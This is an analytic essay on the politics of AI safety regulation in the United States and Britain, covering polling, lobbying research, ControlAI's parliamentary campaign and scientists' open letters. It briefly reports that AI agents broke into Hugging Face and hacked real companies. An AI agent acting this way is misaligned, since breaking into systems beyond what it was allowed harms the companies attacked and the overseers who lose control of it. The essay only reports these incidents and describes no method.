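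Poll results also depend on the answer options. In April 2026, 51% of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, so almost everyone picked a party. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39% did, so many of the preferences in the Fox poll must have been weak.

### Agreement on the goal and disagreement on the means

The same December poll in which eight in ten voters wanted care taken with AI found no agreement on who should oversee it. Of those polled, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. About three-quarters of voters therefore preferred something other than an act of Congress, the outcome many advocates want most.

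Gallup found a similar division. In its survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but 54% thought the government should write them and 53% thought companies should write a shared set together (people could evidently choose both). A company lobbying for voluntary standards can cite this survey as easily as an advocate of binding law can. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted.

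Whether people appear to prefer federal or state action depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation and 15% the states, but a third weren't sure. Fox's May poll let voters assign responsibility to several bodies at once, and 51% gave a great deal of it to the federal government, 54% to the industry and 39% to the states. Opponents of preemption would cite the Fox results and supporters Annenberg's. Neither pollster asked whether a weak federal law should override a strong state one.

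International agreements have less support than domestic rules. Balara reports that voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, a difference within the margin of error. This lack of clear support is a problem for PauseAI's campaign for an international halt.

Respondents agree more on testing. In the Gallup survey, 72% said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Another AI Policy Institute poll found 73% support for mandatory safety measures along with approval by a government board before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. That option combined several requirements, so the result doesn't show how popular the approval board would be alone. Advocates can probably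 claim a public mandate most safely for outside audits.

### Whether majorities get what they want

Even a clear majority for a particular law wouldn't guarantee its passage. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how much public opinion influences policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and estimated support for each change at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They then recorded which side major interest groups took and whether the change happened within four years.

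On their own, the preferences of middle-income Americans predicted policy quite well. When Gilens and Page added the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups to the model, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. An effect of 1 would mean that going from the lowest to the highest level of support raised a policy's chance of adoption by 100 percentage points. Middle-income Americans seemed to get their way mostly when richer people agreed with them.

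Critics think the model can't support this conclusion. The two income groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to tell which group's opinion influenced policy. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the test tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their preferred outcome 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

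The critics are right that this is a small advantage. But the dispute is about whether the rich beat the middle class, and there is little sign that AI safety divides people by income. A more relevant result from the same data is that when 80% of the public supported a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this partly to the American political system's bias towards the status quo. If AI safety rules followed the same pattern, they would fail more often than not, even if all of Gallup's 80% supported the actual bill.

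State governments don't reliably follow majorities either. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each state, on subjects including abortion, health care and education. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. It matched majority opinion more often on prominent issues and in states whose legislatures had longer sessions, higher pay and more staff.

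For advocates, this is a reason to work in states such as California and New York, which have some of the most professional legislatures in the country. It also means that getting more people to notice AI as an issue could help more than gaining a few points in the polls. However, none of the 39 policies resembled an AI safety law. State legislators also can't easily point to a majority in their own state if pollsters have only surveyed the whole country.

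Pepper Culpepper explains why salience would matter in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When few voters pay attention, politicians have little to gain from learning a technical subject and rely on managers who already know it. Businesses can then get most of what they want through lobbying and informal working groups. Once an issue becomes prominent, these advantages help them less because politicians have to answer to voters.

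By this account, growing public attention to AI should already have weakened the industry's influence, but only on questions that voters notice, such as whether to build a data centre. Voters will probably never notice how much computing power should make a company a frontier developer, or how soon it must report an incident. A popular bill could pass while the public is watching and still lose much of its force when legislators and companies settle those details.

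## Turning support into pressure on legislators, and what it costs

Public support affects a bill only through what legislators do. A legislator has to know what constituents think, hear from some of them, have workable text to vote for, and expect voters to remember the vote. Political scientists have tested several of these steps in field experiments on serving politicians. They randomly choose which legislators receive poll results, a phone call or a meeting request, then compare their behaviour with that of the others. Randomising avoids the selection problem in most lobbying research, because the chosen legislators are not already more sympathetic than the rest.

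### From opinion to a vote

Legislators often don't know what people in their districts want. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session, and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results from their districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) estimated that the effect was nearly twice as large once he allowed for information spreading between legislators. But Coppock (2016) reported a coding error in that analysis, so the original finding is safer to rely on.

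The national polls that advocates usually cite can't do the same, since a state senator learns little about her own district from Gallup's 80%. But because the New Mexico results brought legislators closer to local opinion, whatever it was, local polls could also reduce support for a safety bill among legislators from districts where it is unpopular.

Hearing from constituents also changes legislators' votes. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University studied coalitions that asked citizens to contact lawmakers about a bill. In New Hampshire, an average of three emails per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan and found an effect of about 12 points, which did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts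 can influence how legislators vote*).

An effect of that size could decide a close vote. If callers reached every member of a 100-seat chamber and the Michigan result held, the campaign would gain about 12 votes. The result might not hold on a contested bill, because opponents would call too. Legislators also learn less from messages as sending them becomes cheaper. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that 10,000 emails now cost a group about as much as 100, so duplicates and form letters fill legislators' inboxes. A few personal messages may sway legislators more than a few thousand identical ones.

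A meeting gives constituents time to explain a complicated bill, but donors get meetings more easily. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. The members who would attend had all given money to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to some offices, chosen at random. In those offices, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. These were ordinary donors, and Kalla and Broockman expect big donors to get access even more easily.

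The last step, accountability, is less reliable than advocates might hope, because legislators can persuade voters who disagree with them. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler had state legislators write to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue, while other constituents got no letter. Those who received letters moved significantly towards the legislator's position. A legislator who rejects a popular AI safety bill may therefore have to explain the vote, but needn't expect to lose everyone who wanted the bill.

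### What lobbyists supply

None of these experiments covers the drafting of workable bill text. Lobbyists usually provide that text, as part of the help they give lawmakers who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, compare this help to a matching grant, because it adds to work the legislator is willing to do anyway.

Suppose a legislator's office has 40 spare staff hours a month. She wants to advance an AI safety bill and a housing bill, each of which needs 40 hours of research, drafting and vote counting. She slightly prefers the housing bill, so the office spends its hours on that one. If an advocacy group does 30 hours of the work on the AI bill, the office can finish it with 10 of its own and still put 30 into housing, so the AI bill advances even though her opinions haven't changed.

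The same mechanism works against groups that can't afford to help. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes a summary of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's view that legislators, even without being bribed, drift towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support. A legislator who sincerely wants both AI safety rules and faster permits for data centres will probably get further with the permits.

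Legislators still need help from advocates after a law passes. Hall and Miler (2021) apply the subsidy model to legislators who challenge the decisions of government agencies, which takes a lot of work and brings few rewards. If an agency wrote weak rules under an AI safety law, advocates would have to do much of the work of contesting them.

The experimental evidence that lobbyists' expertise influences legislators is weaker than the evidence that phone calls do. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect. This partly fits Hall and Deardorff, who don't expect information to change many minds. But the result should make advocates cautious about assuming a good briefing paper wins votes. The better argument for hiring staff is that sponsors need someone to draft their bills.

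### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Some of advocates' assets are substitutes for money. For example, a group that already has majority support needs less advertising. But it still needs someone to write a bill, and popularity is worth more to a group that has such a person, so the two are complements.

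| Task | What money usually buys | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing legislators local opinion | District polls | Estimates from existing polls, in part |
| Contacting legislators | Advertising and paid phone campaigns | Volunteers |
| Getting meetings | Donations and well-connected lobbyists | Persistent constituents, though often only with junior staff |
| Drafting bills | Lawyers and policy staff | Unpaid specialists, for short periods |
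| Monitoring bills, counting votes and answering amendments | Full-time lobbyists | Very little |
| Rewarding or punishing votes | Election advertising | Voters who care about the issue |

A public campaign adds more to a bill's chance of passing when the bill's text is likely to be ready in time. Suppose that chance is the probability that the text is ready multiplied by the probability that the bill then wins the vote, and that a successful campaign raises the second probability from 30% to 60%. If the text has a 10% chance of being ready, the campaign raises the bill's overall chance from 3% to 6%. If the text has an 80% chance of being ready, the campaign raises the overall chance from 24% to 48%, a gain eight times as large.

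Volunteers can do much of the work of contacting legislators. ControlAI is setting up groups around the United States to brief their federal representatives, according to Amadori, who works there. Monitoring legislation is harder to hand over to volunteers because it comes at short notice. In October 2026 the British government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill at the last substantive stage for amendments. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, expected Parliament to have one real chance to examine it, about a week later. A group that relied on volunteers working in the evenings would have struggled to analyse the clause, propose changes and find members to move them in that time.

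The industry has far more people for this work. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Twelve AI organisations also used outside lobbying firms, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used three each. ControlAI had roughly three people working on the British Parliament.

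A small group of advocates can be useful even when lobbyists outnumber it, but it can start a bill more easily than it can protect the bill's contents. One competent drafter can write a bill however many lobbyists oppose it. Numbers matter more once the bill is written, because each opponent can propose amendments and somebody has to explain each amendment's effect to the sponsor.

### ControlAI in Westminster

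ControlAI's British campaign shows how much a small staff can do by contacting legislators directly. The campaign began in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and ControlAI (2026) reports that it approached every lawmaker. Staff explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence in one-to-one briefings, then asked each politician to sign a public statement. The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

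By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza, who belongs, with a co-author, to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Many of the figures come from ControlAI. Of the signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. If all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted politicians, that would account for about 78 signatures, and the rest would have come by email or before a meeting started.

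ControlAI's success rate of nearly one in two isn't comparable with Bergan's 12 points. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and ControlAI had no randomly chosen comparison group. Signing is also easier than voting against one's party. The statement asked for regulation that the Labour government had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing the government's stated policy.

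The financial cost is unclear because ControlAI calls its budget small "compared to the scale of the problem" without giving a sum. Labour is easier to estimate. Three people working for sixteen months is four staff-years, which gives about 31 signatures per staff-year. Counting all nine to fifteen of the organisation's staff lowers that to between six and ten, though many of them were working on other countries or on publicity.

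Emails produced much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, and lgonza estimates that the emails alone brought in five to ten signatories, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The New Hampshire experiment implies one extra vote for about every 15 emails. The British estimate is rough, and signing a public statement about human extinction is different from voting on a state bill, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the number of emails is a poor guide to their influence.

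ControlAI estimates in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) that $50 million a year would give it "a concrete chance" of achieving an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years. Readers in the discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that the probabilities rest mostly on gut feeling, which the proposal acknowledges in a footnote. The British results can't settle this because they show only what it costs to collect signatures, not to pass laws.

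### Why no frontier AI bill followed

The campaign led to activity in Parliament. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and restrict the inputs needed to build it. ControlAI had drafted that bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

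More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, 93 members at Westminster had signed the milder statement, so support seems to have held up fairly well when ControlAI asked for something more demanding.

It was still far from enough. The government controls most of the Commons' time, so a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without its help. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November. By May, about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had signed ControlAI's statement.

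Friends of the Earth had much wider support when it campaigned for a climate law in 2005. Its Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, built a coalition of more than 100 organisations and won the signatures of 412 MPs, 64% of the total. The government announced a climate bill after 18 months, and it became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth also had the staff to make use of its public support, with 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, as lgonza estimates. The comparison makes mass campaigning look slightly more effective than it is, since most politicians already accepted climate change as a problem. Greenpeace later collected 223,737 voter pledges on climate, but its supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates.

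ControlAI's supporters also don't all want the same law. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include major investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as guardrails. People who want more British AI and people who want to stop the most powerful systems can both support a general statement, but legislators drafting a bill would have to choose between those aims.

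The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued against legislating on the grounds that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. He declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The lawyer John Buyers told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training. Narayan's argument also does not cover superintelligence built abroad, which is where British campaigners expect it to come from.

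Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and Smith warns that more regulation could delay access to them, which is a difficulty for any British law. Burnham has put more effort into an international agreement. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a compact on human control of AI in November 2027. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the compact may be harder to get than a domestic law.

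The government moved part of the way. According to Smith, its October clause would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems and impose sanctions, though mainly where essential services depend on a company's model. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a narrower power to gather information after an AI agent causes an incident through a "loss of oversight or control". Both have reasons for their emphasis, since Smith worries about overregulation and Miller's company monitors AI agents. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

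The clause is not a frontier AI bill on either reading. A month after the government proposed it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed model access, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a system among the gaps in British law. ControlAI's briefings may have made some MPs more willing to act. But Miller writes that the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. By then, the government had rejected the emergency "kill switch" that Sobel's amendment would have created.

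## Scientists' credibility and open letters

ControlAI's staff asked British politicians to accept a claim about human extinction that few of them could check for themselves. Politicians in that position look to scientists, who have mostly expressed their views in open letters and joint statements. Tens of thousands of people have signed these since 2023, including Nobel laureates and, by 2026, the chief scientists of several AI companies. The letters have received plenty of attention and some official response, but there is little sign that any led to a binding law.

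### What a letter can do

At its most basic, an open letter shows that many experts share a worry, which a reporter might otherwise need a week of interviews to establish. An unexpected signatory is also newsworthy.

Letters also make it politically safer for legislators to speak about catastrophic risk. A senator who warns of human extinction on her own authority risks ridicule, but if she quotes a Nobel laureate, her critics have to dispute the laureate's view. This mostly helps legislators who are already worried, just as lobbyists' help with drafting bills mostly helps legislators who already agree with them.

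Experts occasionally sign letters endorsing a particular bill, as some did for California's SB 1047, which others opposed. These letters are the most directly tied to lawmaking, but none of the best-known statements on catastrophic risk endorses a particular bill.

| Date | Statement | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's pause letter | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 |
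| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and executives |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it | More than 700 at launch, later over 50,000 |
| July 2026 | AI employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research | 1,134 on the first day, later over 1,300 |
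| September 2026 | Paper by Hinton, Bengio and others on automated AI research | Reporting rules, ways to slow the research and emergency plans | 22 authors |

When a government acts soon after an open letter, organisers tend to credit the letter, but the timing is weak evidence because letters usually appear when AI is already in the news. The pause letter came out about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Either event could have prompted officials to act without a letter. The evidence is better if officials name the letter as a reason for acting, or adopt a demand that first appeared in it.

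### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause letter covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not AI research in general or products already on the market. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023). ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some other people on the list denied having signed. AI companies did not pause, and Musk announced a new AI company in July 2023. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

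The pause letter's organisers judge it by the attention it got. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credits it with starting a global debate about whether to halt the largest AI experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also points to the European Union, which strengthened its draft AI Act in the following months. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, also mentioned hearings in the US Senate and the British government's AI summit. These claims rest on timing. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the popularity of ChatGPT had given every government a reason to pay attention. Timing is equally weak evidence that the letter failed. The British government promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" in a white paper published the same week, but it must have written most of the paper before the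 letter appeared.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that asked for much less than the pause letter. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposed no policy. People who disagreed about what to do could therefore sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did, although they had not signed the pause letter. In October President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Again, only timing connects the statement to the order. Because the order was not a statute, President Trump could revoke it without Congress, and did so on his first day back in office.

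The 2025 statement made a specific demand. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, its signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) names Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among them. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 sentence but did not sign this statement.

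Nearly a year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Congress has not passed the bill, but in a Data for Progress poll 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The bill's resemblance to the statement is stronger evidence of the statement's influence than the timing is. But other groups had also demanded a ban, and the proposal followed a summer in which AI agents had hacked real companies.

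### The warnings of 2026

The employees' letter attracted attention because of who signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

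In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi thinks the mild wording was necessary to get so many important people to sign. He also quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who criticised the text as "softpedaling" because it did not mention extinction. Even with the mild wording, the signatories differed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but that a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the companies would design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

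The evidence of influence is better here than in the earlier cases, because some members of Congress mentioned the letter or its signatories' warnings. Gottheimer endorsed the letter a week after it appeared and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). In September ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to pass legislation on AI oversight and security. Their organiser, Don Beyer, cited "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" at AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. But Beyer put the hacking incidents first, and Gottheimer said those incidents showed the need for mandatory rules, so both might have said much the same without the letter.

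The government's main response was a voluntary agreement between the White House and six developers on safety principles, which include work with independent auditors. CNA reports that a company faces no stated consequences for ignoring the principles.

The September paper is the most detailed of the five. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The answer depends partly on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. Each new discovery takes more work as the easy ones run out, but better AI also supplies more researchers. Even after full automation, progress would fade if *r* were below 1, but it would speed up if *r* were above 1. Historical data give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing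 else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this.

A paper like this gives a congressional aide something to question, unlike a one-sentence statement. It also identifies a gap in existing law. Current reporting rules, including those in California and New York, either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what the companies must measure. A sponsor could fairly easily draft an amendment to address this. Elsewhere, the paper lists options that policymakers "should consider", including limits on how fast capabilities may grow, but does not choose among them or draft any legislative text.

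The main response so far has come from outside government. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published in late 2026, proposes a special committee of both chambers of Congress to deal with automated AI research. Even if Congress agreed, the committee would still have to produce a bill and get it passed.

### Whether warnings persuade people

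In survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms such as bias and job losses, which still worried people more (Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* summarises the results). These findings are evidence against some critics' argument that open letters about extinction distract individual readers from problems AI is already causing. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that governments and funders could still be distracted.

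Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not who delivered it, so their work doesn't show how much scientists add to its effect. Research on consensus messages comes closer to showing this. In theory, people who learn that most scientists agree on something raise their estimate of the agreement, then change their own beliefs, and then become more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found this pattern in two experiments. However, the message concerned beneficial uses of AI, and it worked partly by making people hopeful. A warning of extinction would have to work through fear, and scientists agree less about extinction than about useful applications.

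A smaller study suggests that warnings mostly affect newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and the study had no comparison group, so it is not good evidence that the general public would shift in the same way.

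Greater concern may also fail to produce action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms such as unemployment. They work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in the question. But the finding fits the polls in which extinction ranks last among worries about AI.

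### Trust and party

Scientists are among the most trusted groups in the United States. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 77% of 5,111 adults surveyed in October 2025 were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. The share was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Republicans' confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly recovered.

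The parties differ more about whether scientists should take part in policy debates. In an earlier Pew survey, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in them, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). Many Republicans therefore trust scientists but would rather they stayed out of policy. A letter that describes a danger may persuade more of them than one that demands a law, although a demand is more useful to a legislator writing a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so advocates can't rely only on the party that trusts scientists more.

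Neither survey asked specifically about AI researchers. Many of the best-known researchers run or work for companies, and Pew found that people have the least confidence in business leaders and elected officials.

### Disagreement and self-interest

Opponents of regulation can also quote distinguished scientists. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he took no part in the September paper. Opponents can also quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that current language models are close to human-level intelligence, but he signed the pause letter and supports regulation.

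Experts as a whole seem less worried about AI than the public is, so LeCun is not alone in his scepticism. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public judged 71 possible developments in AI. The experts' average risk score was 19%, compared with 35% for the public, and the experts also expected AI to be more useful. A sceptical legislator can therefore fairly say that the people who sign letters about extinction are not a representative sample of their profession.

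A legislator can have reason to regulate AI even if experts don't agree that catastrophe is likely. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that respondents to the largest survey of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a non-negligible probability, and that experts broadly support regulation and safety measures. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both support mandatory testing. They would probably disagree about a ban, so division among experts does more to weaken the case for stronger demands.

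Signatories' employers create a different problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the employees' letter. A reader may wonder whether the company steered its staff towards a request that would not hurt it for now. But the signatories were warning about their own products, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as a rival's complaint or an outsider's misunderstanding. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the company scientists behind the September paper signed in a personal capacity. This separates their views from their employers' official positions, but not from their financial interests.

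Company scientists' expertise can also be used to argue against legislation. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules than the people building the technology, and that any regulation should be a partnership with the industry. Someone who accepts the employees' expertise could agree with him. Advocates who use the employees' warning to support a binding law therefore also have to argue that competitive pressure may keep people who understand a danger from dealing with it, as the employees themselves wrote.

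### What expert access has achieved

The policy writer Anton Leicht considers high expert credibility one of the AI safety movement's two strongest assets, along with the public's vague support for regulation. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he warns that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. If scientists endorse whatever attracts popular support, legislators may stop treating them as neutral advisers, and a reputation for being right is harder for a group to regain than lost money or volunteers.

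Transformer replies that advocates have already tried relying on a few well-connected experts working in private, and "it's not working". Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First argues that Congress will write its AI laws for whichever organised constituencies turn up.

The federal record supports the reply. Hinton briefed members of Congress in private in September 2026 and told them they had "maybe a year" to act. Substantive regulation was still stalled in the Senate, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, and the House was leaving for its election recess. But a private meeting does little for a legislator who needs public cover, and popular campaigns haven't produced a federal law either. Transformer estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March. Leicht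 is probably right that credibility is hard to regain, but protecting it is useful only if scientists eventually risk some of it on a particular bill.

Coalitions can supply some of the detail that scientists' letters lack. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. Senators can check whether a draft bill meets these requests. They couldn't do this with the request for "tools" in the employees' letter, because a senator could endorse that request while opposing every bill on offer.

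Repeating a general warning probably has less effect each time. Reuters/Ipsos polling found no real rise in fears of losing control of AI, although the superintelligence statement, the employees' letter and the September paper all came out between the two polls. Most people who are open to the warning may have heard it already. The new letters may still have helped to keep the subject prominent, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the hacking incidents. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn about catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). She already supported a pause and a ban, and the colleagues she was trying to persuade had heard the same scientists.

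### Employees as a source of pressure

AI companies can ignore an outside scientist more easily than their own researchers, whom they need to build models. Employees also know about incidents before the public does, and they risk their salaries and shares by speaking out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A week later, ARI's coalition cited whistleblowers' accounts in its letter to the Senate, so advocates at least found such accounts useful.

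One person who resigns can be replaced, and loses access to the company's secrets. A large group has more power, but its members need to know that others will join them, and an open letter can show them this. In early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one against government pressure to loosen their companies' limits on military AI. They wrote that the pressure would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. "Pacing the Frontier" similarly showed staff what their colleagues thought about slowing down.

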